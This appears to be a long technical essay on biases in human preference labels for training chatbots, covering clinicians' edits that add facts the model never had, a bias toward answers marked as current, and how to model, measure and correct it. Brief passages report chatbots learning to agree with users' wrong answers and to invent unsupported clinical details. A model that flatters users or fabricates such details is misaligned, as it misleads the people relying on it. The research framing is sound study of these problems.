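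The setting also affects how often people leave drafts alone. No editor in Nvidia's data returned a response unchanged, but Nvidia had paid them to edit and had removed the responses that seemed perfect. Writers paid to polish paragraphs changed even their favorites, so an edit from a paid editor is weaker evidence that the draft had a fault. Someone answering email between meetings will probably leave even a flawed draft unchanged, which makes an untouched draft from a busy user weaker evidence of approval.

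### Edits based on information the model lacked

An edit can improve a document and still be a bad training example. Doctors increasingly use AI tools that draft a clinical note from the audio of a visit. The doctor then corrects and signs the note, and may add a lab result that arrived later or something the patient mentioned in the corridor. These additions improve the note, but the model had no access to the information, so a model that learns to produce them will have to make them up.

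Jeong and colleagues examined 30,000 anonymized records from a deployed note-taking product, covering more than 50 medical specialties in the United States. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's inputs didn't support. An AI system flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers reviewed 20 by hand and confirmed 80% of them. Multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6%.

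Because the confirmation rate comes from only 20 reviewed notes, the result could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about half. It also leaves out unsupported additions in notes that the AI system failed to flag. The problem is common either way, but the figure counts notes with at least one such addition, and most of the other changes in those notes may be usable.

The researchers couldn't publish the real records, so they built a semi-synthetic dataset for their training experiments. Three small open models summarized patients' hospital stays from earlier notes in MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written, so the added facts came from real clinicians but the edits were synthetic. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and judged that a professional might reasonably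 make each one.

The researchers then trained the three models to imitate the edited summaries. Afterward, the models' summaries included more of the medical terms that clinicians had used, but also more claims that the earlier notes didn't support. On a five-point scale of accuracy, scored against those notes, all three models got worse:

| Model | Before training | After training on all edits |
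|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.92 | 1.95 |

To filter the edits, an AI system split each edited summary into separate changes and checked them against the earlier notes. The researchers undid the changes that the notes didn't support. Models trained on the filtered summaries kept much of the improvement in coverage with little or no loss of accuracy, even though their summaries were longer than the untrained models' and so had more opportunities for error.

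A stricter filter also removed changes that seemed to reflect one clinician's personal style. Eight nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients without knowing which model had written them:

| Training data | More faithful to the notes than the untrained model | About the same | Less faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 20% or less in total with "about the same" | | 80% |
| Unsupported edits removed | 30% | 60% | 10% |
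| Unsupported and personal edits removed | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Ten patients are too few to rank the two filters, but the difference from unfiltered training is large. The stricter filter is also hard to interpret because the AI system was poor at recognizing personal style. It agreed with experts on only 13 of 25 edits, which is close to chance. It did better on unsupported additions, agreeing with clinicians on 78% of the edits to Gemma's summaries.

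GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and sorted them, which may have made the sorting easier than it would be with real doctors' changes. The main findings largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the edits instead, but GPT-5.5 had still written them.

The researchers used edited summaries only as demonstrations in this training, not in preference pairs, but the same danger seems likely with pairs. If the edited note is always labeled better than the draft, and often contains facts from outside the record, a reward model can learn to favor confident, specific details whether or not anything supports them. A blind comparison might not catch the problem, because a reader who sees only the two notes may also prefer the more detailed one. The reader would need the records the model had, and time to check them.

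## What a bias toward the incumbent does to a reward model, and how to measure it

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for how a screen presents two responses, but it is easy to add one. If rC is the challenger's score, rI is the incumbent's score and δ is the incumbent shift in log-odds, then:

P(challenger chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rC − rI − δ)))

In a fresh pairwise choice, δ is zero and the formula reduces to the usual one. If an incumbent wins 58% of the time against an equally good challenger, δ = ln(0.58/0.42) ≈ 0.32. The 58% is hypothetical, but the eight-point gain over 50% is at the top of the range Barber and co-authors found for the wording of ballot measures.

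| Challenger's lead in score | Wins in a blind choice | Wins against a marked incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 57.4% | 49.4% |
| 1.5 | 81.8% | 76.4% |

With this bias, a slightly better challenger loses slightly more often than it wins, while a much better one still wins easily. When developers compare two good models, the contest is usually close, so a shift of this size can change the winner.

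### Home advantage

Statisticians met the same problem in taste tests, where people may favor whatever they taste first, and in sport, where the home team has an advantage. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe a solution that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977, which multiplies the home team's strength by a number γ:

P(home team wins) = γ × home strength / (γ × home strength + visitor's strength)

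A team's strength is the exponential of its score, so ln γ corresponds to δ, and the home team corresponds to the incumbent. In *test baseball*, an example included with the statistics package BradleyTerry2, the home advantage is 0.302, so evenly matched teams would win about 57.5% of their home games. This happens to be close to the hypothetical 58%.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) classes home advantage as a property of the comparison, not the team, because it can change from one match to the next. An incumbent label is also a property of the comparison.

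A single δ for every pair may be too simple. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, lets order effects grow with the competitors' strength and demonstrates the model on games from the US Chess Open. If loss aversion causes the incumbent shift, δ will instead grow with the value of what the challenger removes.

The incumbent label may sway only some annotators rather than shift the log-odds by a constant δ. Suppose 16% of annotators always pick the incumbent and the rest ignore the label. An equally good incumbent still wins 58% of the time, as it does under a constant δ, so we can't tell the two apart from evenly matched pairs alone. But the challenger that wins 81.8% of blind choices would win only 68.7% against a marked incumbent, compared with 76.4% under a constant δ. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's straight line, in which about one in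 six people switch to the status quo, has the same form as the 16% example. A study of the incumbent shift should therefore include some pairs in which one option is clearly better.

### When the incumbent is always the older model

A developer who always marks the older model's answer as current can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the model, because each model's label never changes. Baseball statisticians can estimate home advantage because every team plays both at home and away.

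Suppose the older model writes long answers and the newer one writes short answers that are better by 0.3. With a δ of 0.32, the short answers win 49.4% of the time. The developer would get the same result if the short answers were worse by 0.02 and annotators ignored the incumbent label. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would make the 49.4% estimate more precise but would not distinguish the two cases.

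*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example of this problem for AI judges that may favor or disfavor models from their own family. Two judges compare the same two models, and each judge picks each model half the time. These choices would look the same whether the models were equally good and the judges fair, or one model would win 73% of fair comparisons but both judges were biased against it by just enough to cancel its advantage.

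A reward model receives only the prompt and the responses, so it can fit the incumbent's extra wins only through features of the text. If the older model's answers are longer, the reward model can learn to score all long answers about 0.32 too high, including those from models that were never the incumbent. If the two models' answers were indistinguishable in style, the reward model would have no feature to link to the extra wins, and the shift would act more like noise. Indistinguishable answers are unlikely from models with styles as recognizable as those of GPT-4o and GPT-5.

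*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves when a preference for whichever response comes first can be separated from the quality of the responses. The paper studies AI judges, but the same algebra applies to an incumbent label. Showing one pair both ways is enough if a chain of comparisons connects all the models. A loop of different pairs can also work if the labels around it do not cancel out.

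The condition means that developers who always mark the older model as the incumbent can still measure δ if they also compare models two generations apart. Suppose δ is 0.32 and each generation is better than the last by 0.3. When raters compare model 2 with model 1, or model 3 with model 2, the challenger's log-odds of winning are 0.3 − 0.32 = −0.02, and the developer can't tell how much of that is δ. But if raters also compare model 3 with model 1, model 3's log-odds are 0.6 − 0.32 = 0.28. The two single steps add up to −0.04, which is lower than 0.28 by exactly δ.

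This calculation fails if δ is larger when the challenger differs more from the incumbent, as loss aversion predicts. It also assumes that score differences add up exactly, which may not be true of real preferences. It is much safer to use the same pair and mark each answer as the incumbent in turn.

### When chance decides which answer to mark

If the developer flips a coin for each judgment to decide which answer to mark as the incumbent, the errors almost cancel. The better answer would win 57.4% of blind choices. With the marking, it wins 49.4% of the time as the challenger and 65.1% as the incumbent, an average of about 57.3%.

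The opposing biases don't cancel completely because the formula linking scores to choices is curved. Liu and colleagues show that for an order effect, averaging over both orders multiplies score differences between similar responses by about 1 − D². For an incumbent label, D would be the difference between the shares of choices that two equally good responses get when one is marked as the incumbent. Here D is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, so the multiplier is about 0.97. The reward model still ranks the responses correctly, but with slightly smaller gaps between their scores.

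Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 15 AI judges, estimating each judge's preference for the first response on one set of prompts and the shrinkage on another. Predicted and observed shrinkage had a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time seems only 36% as sensitive to quality as it is. Copilot Arena's users picked the top suggestion 82% of the time, a rate that would remove about 40% of each score difference between similar suggestions.

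*Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) describes two remedies for order effects in AI judges, averaging the judgments from both orders or fitting a home-advantage term. Only the second also removes the shrinkage, and it requires the developer to have stored which response came first. For an incumbent label, the developer would have to store which response carried the label.

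The two responses also have to be equally likely to be marked as the incumbent within each kind of comparison. A developer could mark long and short answers equally often overall, but mark mostly long ones on medical questions and mostly short ones on poems. The reward model could then learn to prefer long answers to medical questions and short poems. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the judge favors whichever response comes first, and the better response comes first only 40% of the time. The fitted sensitivity is then 0.53, when the true value is 1.

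Random assignment still leaves some imbalance by chance, but the imbalance shrinks as the data grow. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows mathematically that when the order is random, an order effect's influence on an item's score falls with the square root of the number of comparisons. With a δ of 0.32, the typical leftover error would be about 0.03 after 100 comparisons and 0.003 after 10,000. Most preference datasets have only a few labels for each pair, so the reward model has to average over the many pairs that share a style.

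Randomization works less well if some annotators always pick the incumbent. If 16% did so, the answer that would win 81.8% of the time without the bias would win 76.7% on average, compared with 81.3% under a constant δ. The answers would still be ranked correctly.

### How training enlarges a small gap

The bias grows when a developer uses the reward model to train a chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this effect for a different bias, annotators' tendency to favor responses that agree with the user. RLHF usually rewards the chatbot for high scores and penalizes it for moving away from the model it started as. Ideal training multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(k × reward), where k is the strength of optimization, and then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

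Suppose the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, they are equally good, and the reward model gives every long answer an extra 0.32. Training then multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.32k):

| Strength of optimization, k | Share of long answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 96% |

At a strength of 1, the chatbot writes long answers as often as annotators chose them. Under stronger optimization, it writes them almost always, even though annotators preferred them only modestly. The shift would be less tidy in practice than in this example, because real answers of each length have a range of scores. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few exceptionally high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of this shift under strong optimization.

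They tested their theory on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. Picking the top-scoring response from larger sets of candidates made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This is good evidence that a gap in average reward predicts which way behavior changes. However, they didn't trace the gap back to particular human labels, and none of the responses was presented as the incumbent.

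### What randomly swapped labels can and cannot show

Wu, who found that most annotators didn't report a swapped choice, also measured how swapped labels affect reward models. He took 160,800 training pairs from an Anthropic dataset and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. He then trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

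Wu measured each model's accuracy (the share of test pairs in which it gave the chosen response the higher score) and its margin (the average difference between the two scores). According to a curve he fitted to the results, swapping 16.3% of labels halved the DeBERTa model's margin, and swapping 32.6% halved Gemma's. Accuracy fell much less, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

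Much of this result follows from arithmetic. If people prefer one response 90% of the time, swapping about 19% of the labels reduces that to 75%, which halves the log-odds. For close pairs, halving the log-odds takes nearly 25%. In both cases the majority still favors the same response, so a reward model with unlimited data would lose no accuracy until half the labels were wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reward models are fragile, but it shows that accuracy is a poor warning sign of wrong labels.

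Reversing the order of responses does more damage than shrinking the margin between their scores. If every score difference halved, a developer could double the rewards and get the same chatbot. But swapping 10% of the labels reversed the DeBERTa model's ranking of 11% of response pairs, compared with a model trained on the original labels, and swapping 30% reversed about 20%.

To check the consequences, Wu had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model pick the best. The more labels he had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random choice, as scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. Swapping half the labels left no information in them, so the picks were no better than random. But the reward model trained on those labels still gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching only those scores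 would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

When Wu reversed the preference labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal nearly vanished in both models, but most of it remained when he reversed the 30% with the largest margins. Marking an option as the incumbent should also have most of its effect on close pairs. The harm should be much smaller, though, because Wu reversed every label in the group he targeted, while a δ of 0.32 would change about eight in 100 labels on an evenly matched pair.

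Random swaps are an imperfect stand-in for a bias because they change choices in both directions. If a challenger wins 57.4% of blind choices, randomly swapping 8% of those choices lowers its share to 56.3%, and no rate of random swapping below 50% could make it lose. An incumbent label that moves about 8% of the choices toward the incumbent lowers the challenger's share to 49.4%.

Label noise and a bias toward the incumbent would also cause different errors in the trained models. As Wu swapped more labels, his DeBERTa model made fewer confident judgments, but it didn't make more confident mistakes. A model trained on labels that always favor the older model's style could become confidently wrong about that style. Noise isn't entirely neutral, though, since the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. This may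 be because length is easy to learn when the labels contain little other information.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, studied something closer to a one-directional bias. They built answer pairs from questions designed to trigger reasoning errors. By default, they labeled the biased answer as better three times as often as the sound one. They then had an AI judge estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and gave suspect choices less weight in training. The resulting models favored the biased answers less often than models trained without the adjustment.

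That method relies on the bias being visible in the chosen answer, as with the error of treating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. An answer chosen because it was labeled current on the screen looks like any other chosen answer, so an AI judge can't detect the bias unless the developer has recorded the label.

### Kahneman–Tversky optimization is about something else

Kahneman–Tversky optimization, or KTO, does not correct for the incumbent shift, although it takes its name and mathematics from the psychologists who proposed loss aversion. The method, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, trains a model on responses that people have called desirable or undesirable. Its reference point and separate weights for gains and losses are part of the training calculation and don't reflect how the options were presented to the annotator.

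KTO calculates the ratio of a response's probability under the model in training to its probability under a fixed copy of the starting model. It compares the logarithm of that ratio with a reference point, which measures how far the model has moved from the starting copy overall. The software estimates the reference point by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. The reference point is meant to control how quickly an example stops influencing the training. Annotators never see it, and it would be the same whichever response their screen had marked as current.

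The developer chooses the weights for gains and losses. In experiments with gambles, Kahneman and Tversky found that a typical person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. By default, KTO weighs desirable and undesirable responses equally. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise changing the weights mainly to make up for having more examples of one kind than the other.

The method doesn't need human annotators. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO, keeping the same reference point, to train models that write code.

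Developers with pairwise labels can use KTO by treating each chosen response as desirable and each rejected one as undesirable, but any bias toward the incumbent in those labels carries over. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when annotators disagree about two responses and the weights are equal, a KTO update favors the response that the majority prefers. This helps with random errors, but if presenting one response as the incumbent reduces support for the better response from 57% to 49%, KTO will favor the wrong one.

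### The missing experiment

A direct test would show comparable annotators the same pairs of AI responses in four ways:

- Blind: the screen calls the answers "Response 1" and "Response 2".
- A marked: the screen calls answer A the current response and B a proposed replacement.
- B marked: the labels are the other way round.
- Edit: the screen describes one answer as a revised version of the other, with chance deciding which.

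Every group sees the same texts, so differences between the groups must come from the presentation. In the edit version, annotators judge a supposed revision but don't type anything. Researchers who also want to study real editing could add a fifth group that edits the answers, and have blind readers compare each edited answer with its original.

A separate coin flip should decide which answer appears on the left. If the current response always came first, as the status quo did in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire, the result would mix the effect of the label with the effect of position. Xiao and colleagues tested people on the status quo before they chose, but here the researchers should wait until annotators have chosen before asking whether they noticed the label.

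The blind group, which the light bulb experiments lacked, shows how far each of the two marks shifts choices.

Each person should judge a given pair only once. If someone picked the short rice answer in the blind version and then saw the long one marked as current, their second choice could be influenced by a wish to stay consistent with the first, as well as by the label.

### How many judgments it would take

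Suppose the answers are evenly matched and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing a marked group with the blind group takes about 1,565 independent judgments in each. Comparing the two marked groups takes only about 392 in each, because the marks shift choices in opposite directions. The groups therefore differ by ten points, and doubling the difference cuts the required number of judgments by about three-quarters.

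| Shift from each mark | Judgments per group, marked against blind | Judgments per group, A marked against B marked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,806 | 2,452 |
| 5 points | 1,565 | 392 |
| 8 points | 609 | 153 |

These numbers are easily achievable. Zhu and colleagues collected 1,800 judgments for each task under each set of labels. It would be sensible to start with the two marked groups, which need fewer judgments, and to collect the larger blind group if their results differ.

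Lopsided pairs provide less information about δ. If annotators split 80–20 on a pair in a blind choice, measuring δ equally well takes about 56% more judgments than with an even split. Researchers still need some lopsided pairs to test whether δ is constant, but close pairs are better for testing whether it exists.

The figures assume independent judgments, and a real study would ask each annotator for many. Some people will be more inclined than others to favor whatever is current, so 20 judgments from one person are worth less than one judgment from each of 20 people. The usual correction multiplies the number by:

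1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. With 20 judgments each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which raises the number of judgments from 1,565 to about 3,050, from roughly 153 people. The 0.05 is a guess, and a small pilot study could estimate the correlation.

Good study design recovers some of the loss. If each annotator sees the long answer marked as the incumbent in some pairs and the short answer marked in others, a general preference for long answers makes them win more often in both cases, so it cancels out when the two are compared. Differences in how strongly the mark sways people don't cancel out, so recruiting more annotators is better than asking each one for more judgments. Using the same pairs in every group also prevents one group from getting better challengers than another.

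The analysis also has to account for repeated judgments by the same person or on the same prompt. Cattelan describes models that adjust each option's score separately for each person. Liu and colleagues ran simulations in which several judges assessed each prompt. When they treated the judgments as independent, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 83% of the time. Grouping the judgments by prompt restored the proper rate. A study of incumbent bias would need to group them by both prompt and annotator.

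### Separating effort, recommendation and loss aversion

If the marked groups differ, the researchers could then find out why by varying the marked screen in three ways, each of which should remove one of the likely causes.

| Change to the marked screen | If effort is the cause | If an implied recommendation is the cause | If loss aversion is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither answer is ticked in advance, and choosing either takes one click | Shift shrinks | No change | No change |
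| Annotators learn that a coin flip decided which answer to call current | No change | Shift disappears | No change |
| The challenger adds something useful and removes nothing | No change | No change | Shift disappears |

The first change should be part of the main experiment, so that the effort of clicking can't explain the result. A version with the current answer ticked in advance would show how much that effort adds. To check whether annotators skim the challenger, the researchers could hide each answer until the annotator opens it and record how long each stays open.

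Telling annotators that a coin flip decided which answer was labeled current is the cleanest test of whether they treat the label as a recommendation, because a random label gives no information about quality. Some annotators may not believe the message, though, and others may stop thinking of the answer as current, which would also weaken loss aversion. If the label still shifts annotators' choices after they read the message, that would be strong evidence against the recommendation explanation, but if the shift disappears, the result would be harder to interpret.

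Explaining the shift takes more data than detecting it. Suppose marking an option as the incumbent shifts choices toward it by five points, but only when the challenger removes something. To detect that difference, researchers need four groups, one with A marked and one with B marked for each kind of challenger. With about 785 independent judgments per group, the total is 3,140. That is about four times the 784 needed to detect a five-point shift by comparing one group with A marked to one with B marked.

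The researchers could also use the same labels to test what a reward model learns from the bias, by training one model on the blind labels, one on all the marked labels, and one on only those in which the older model's answer was marked. If the analysis above is right, the first two should nearly agree, and the third should give higher scores to the older model's style. This test would require a much larger dataset than the experiment on annotators. A few thousand judgments can reveal a five-point shift in people's choices, but Wu trained each reward model on 160,800 pairs.

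## Which label to train on when presentations disagree

Suppose an annotator picks the long answer about rice when the screen marks it as current, and the short answer when the screen marks that as current. The developer then has two contradictory labels for the same pair of texts. Estimating and subtracting δ is a statistical problem, but whether the developer should subtract it depends on why the annotator's choice changed.

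### Four readings of a changed label

The blind choice may be the annotator's real preference. Someone who asks a chatbot about freezing rice will see one unlabeled answer, so a preference that appears only when an answer is marked "current" doesn't help them. This interpretation fits the rice answers well, because annotators can read both and it doesn't matter which one the company used first. But a blind screen is only one way to present the answers, and viewing them side by side distorts choices in other ways.

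Favoring the incumbent can also be a real preference. Suppose a technical writer has a 40-page manual that says "cold store" throughout and asks a chatbot to improve one paragraph. The new paragraph is clearer but says "freezer unit." A writer who saw only the two paragraphs would choose the new one, but that blind choice would be misleading, because using the new paragraph in the manual would force changes on the other pages or confuse readers. If the manual had said "freezer unit" throughout, the writer would have favored the new paragraph, and this would be consistent with keeping the old one here.

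Familiarity may have value too. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) count a preference for the status quo as a bias only if it is inappropriate. They point out that students who kept their mugs may have grown attached to them, which would make keeping them sensible.

Sometimes the annotator had no settled preference. Someone who would be happy with either of two birthday poems still has to click on one, and may choose the one marked "current" just to break the tie. The blind label is no better here, since it may depend on which poem the annotator read last. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting answers with no preference behind them, but keeping more of the preferences that people construct on the spot. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a developer can reasonably train on.

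Finally, the mark may have been evidence of quality. Suppose a company's pharmacists approve every current answer about mixing medicines, and the annotator can't check either answer. Deferring to the mark is wiser than guessing, whichever answer has it. But the label then repeats the pharmacists' opinion, so a developer who counts both their approval and the label counts one opinion twice. If the mark was assigned at random, an annotator who took it as a sign of quality was misled.

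### Counting only choices that hold under every presentation

Economists face the same problem when they want to respect people's choices but those choices depend on a default. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule, under which A ranks above B only if the person is never willing to choose B when A is also available, however the options are presented. If an annotator picks the short rice answer under both marks and on a blind screen, the rule ranks it above the long one. The rule ranks neither answer above the other for an annotator who picks whichever one is marked.

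Applying the rule requires separating the options from their presentation. Bernheim and Rangel count labeling an option as the status quo as a feature of presentation. For harder cases, they suggest asking whether the feature would still matter if someone else made the choice. A person who prefers red cars will still care about the color when another person picks the car. Training a chatbot delegates choices in much the same way. The writer will still care whether a paragraph matches the manual's vocabulary when the chatbot chooses the paragraph, so consistency is part of the option. The word "current" on an annotator's screen doesn't matter to someone who asks the chatbot about rice, so it is part of the presentation.

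Bernheim and Rangel prove that if a person was willing to choose an option under some presentation, their rule never ranks it below another option that was available. No other rule with this property settles more cases. They also prove that the ranking can't be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A. That guarantee requires knowing what people would choose from larger sets as well as from pairs, so it doesn't cover ordinary pairwise labels.

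An analyst may discard some choices and so settle more cases. The best reason to discard a choice is evidence that the person misperceived the options. For example, Americans in Britain sometimes step into traffic because they look the wrong way, not because they want to be hit. A record showing that an annotator never opened the challenger would be similar evidence.

Other ways to choose between the labels are weaker. Using the choice a person makes under most presentations is unreliable because a developer can invent any number of presentations, and a rare one may be the clearest. Asking the annotator which of their two labels should count adds a third choice, which may also depend on how the developer asks.

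### Learning from people who choose against the mark

The rule concerns one person's choices under every presentation, but most annotators judge a pair only once. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much a researcher can learn about preferences from a group's choices. Suppose the screen marks one of the two answers at random, and the mark only ever pulls people toward the marked answer. Anyone who picks the short answer when the long one is marked would also pick it if the short one were marked. So a single choice against the mark reveals a preference that holds under both presentations.

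Here are invented results for two pairs:

| | Rice answers (A is the long one) | Birthday poems |
|---|---|---|
| Picked A with A marked | 35% | 62% |
| Picked A with B marked | 20% | 44% |
| Would pick A under either mark | 20% | 44% |
| Would pick B under either mark | 65% | 38% |
| Would follow the mark | 15% | 18% |

The first two rows are data and the others follow from them. Let a be the share who pick A with A marked, and b the share who pick A with B marked. Among people with stable choices, the share who prefer A is:

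b / (b + 1 − a)

This gives about 24% for the long rice answer (20 of 85) and 54% for poem A (44 of 82). Applied to the same two marks, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank the long rice answer higher for 20% of annotators, rank the short one higher for 65%, and leave 15% undecided.

The share of all annotators who prefer the long rice answer must be between 20% and 35%, so the short answer has a majority whatever the undecided people want. The share who prefer poem A is between 44% and 62%, and it is a majority only if more than 6 of the 18 undecided people in every 100 prefer that poem. More data of the same kind would not settle this, because a choice that follows the mark doesn't show which poem the person prefers.

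The method also assumes that the mark doesn't change which option is better for the person. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, which is a sensible change and not a framing effect. The writer with the manual breaks this assumption. The method further assumes that people with stable choices are right about what they prefer. An annotator who always picks the more confident of two medical answers will look stable, even if they would reject that answer if they learned it was wrong.

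A subtler error comes from contrarians, annotators who may read "proposed replacement" as a recommendation and always pick the challenger. If 6% of the annotators in the rice example did this, the data would look the same, but only 14% would have a stable preference for the long answer and 59% for the short one, so the long answer's true share among stable choosers would be 19% instead of 24%. Contrarians always pull the estimate toward an even split. With enough of them, an option can win whichever option is marked as the incumbent, even though most people prefer the other one.

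Goldin and Reck tried the method on pension enrollment at a large US company. When employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined, and when the company enrolled them automatically, 85.9% stayed in. If there were no contrarians, the default made no difference to 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of those wanted to join. The figure for the whole workforce depends on what the economists assume about the rest:

| Assumption about the other employees | Share of all employees who want to join |
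|---|---|
| None | 49.1–85.9% |
| They resemble stable choosers of the same age, sex, race and pay | 75.0% |
| They follow the default because the choice matters less to them | 69.2% |

If the economists also allowed for contrarians, the share could be anything from 35% to 100%.

In these data, the groups with more stable choosers were also keener on joining, so stable choosers probably weren't typical. Annotators could differ similarly. For example, people who know about food safety may ignore the mark and prefer the detailed rice answer. Counting only stable choices would then give them extra weight.

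One way to learn about annotators whose choices depend on the presentation is to make the decision easier, for instance by giving a random half of all annotators more time. In a made-up example from Goldin and Reck, an easier decision raises the share of people who choose the same option regardless of presentation from 75% to 95%. The share who consistently choose the first option rises by five percentage points, so a quarter of the 20% who became consistent prefer it.

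The pension data also provided a rough check of whether people took the default as advice. If they had, employees outside the automatic scheme should have moved their contributions toward its default rate, but they did not. A developer could run a similar check by telling annotators which kind of answer the company currently uses, then having them compare answers blind.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test for the debate over enhancing human intelligence. It applies to people who think that raising some quantity would make things worse. If they think that lowering it would also make things worse, they have to explain why the present level is better than the levels near it. Most levels aren't, so without an explanation it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

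If an annotator rejects both a longer and a shorter replacement for the current rice answer, we can ask why the current length would be best. There may be a good reason to reject both. The company may have tested many lengths, much as Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution has probably tuned the size of the human heart. They also accept that the burden of changing can outweigh the benefit, and give the example of the United States switching to the metric system.

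A second thought experiment deals with the effort of changing. A poison in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent therapy exactly offsets it. Years later the poison fades, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start unless they act. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. The extra intelligence therefore seems good in itself, and worth the adjustment it requires. For the manual, we can ask whether the writer would keep "cold store" if every page needed rewriting anyway. If so, the effort of changing the other pages can't be the reason for keeping it.

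The reversal test is of little use for most preference labels, because it needs a quantity that can go up or down, such as length. Replacing one poem with another has no opposite. The test is also less decisive for large changes, since the best value could easily lie somewhere in a wide range. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that defenders of the status quo have another way to meet the burden of proof. Even where the test works, it only identifies a suspicious preference, not which answer the developer should record as better.

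### What each remedy assumes

A developer who hides the mark assumes that being the incumbent makes no difference to whoever will use the answer. When it does make a difference, the developer can often still hide the mark and give annotators the information that makes it matter. Annotators who see the whole manual can check whether a paragraph's vocabulary matches the rest. If the developer also puts the manual in the prompt, the reward model can learn to score consistent paragraphs higher, which it can't learn from a label that merely favored the old paragraph. For the medical answers, hiding the mark makes sense only if the annotators have the expertise or the sources to judge them. Hiding it doesn't help with a user's own draft, because users know which text is theirs.

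Randomizing the mark splits the votes of those who follow it equally between the two answers, which is fair only if they don't mostly prefer the same answer on reflection. In the rice example, randomizing gives the long answer 27.5%, compared with 24% among stable choosers. Goldin and Reck note that randomizing the wording of a referendum also pulls the result toward an even split, which can change the outcome if the measure needs more than a simple majority. If the mark is a factual claim, such as which answer is current, randomizing makes it false half the time, and annotators who find out may distrust the rest of the instructions.

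Modeling the shift with a δ term treats all of it as error. For the writer with the manual, subtracting δ would remove a real preference, and the chatbot could learn to reword documents needlessly. A developer could subtract δ for questions about rice and keep it for edits to existing documents, but would need to know the tasks to decide this, because the labels look the same in both cases.

Asking twice and keeping only stable labels assumes that the first answer doesn't influence the second. Goldin and Reck warn that the order in which people see two presentations may affect their choices. Filtering also makes preferences look stronger. In the rice example, 27% of annotators pick the long answer in a blind choice, which gives a log-odds gap of about 1.0 in favor of the short one. Among annotators who choose the same answer both times, the gap is about 1.2, so a reward model trained on their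 labels would learn a larger difference in quality than the blind choices support.

Stable labels aren't necessarily valid, either. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks can't detect annotators who interpret the criterion in an unintended way but apply it reliably. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "detailed" would pass every check. The researchers also leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators by consistency improves a reward model, so developers should test this before discarding data.

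Allowing ties is the natural remedy when annotators have no settled preference and will admit it. In opinion surveys, adding a "don't know" option can change the results dramatically, according to research that Ghafouri and colleagues cite. A developer should offer separate options for "these are equally good" and "I can't tell", because a single tie button would combine them. Allowing ties doesn't cancel the effect of marking one option as "current". The mark may turn a narrow win for the challenger into a tie, and if the developer then drops the ties, the challenger loses a vote it would have had in a blind comparison.

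### Letting an AI judge discount biased labels

Horter and colleagues, whose AI judge reduces the influence of suspect choices, start from the assumption that people have true preferences which biases can hide. The judge estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a bias, and the label's weight in training is:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The weight falls from near 1 to near 0 as D rises past a threshold θ, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger of two tests, covering 29 kinds of bias, the starting model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Standard training on the mostly biased labels reduced this to about 1.7%, while training with the adjusted weights raised it to 67.6%.

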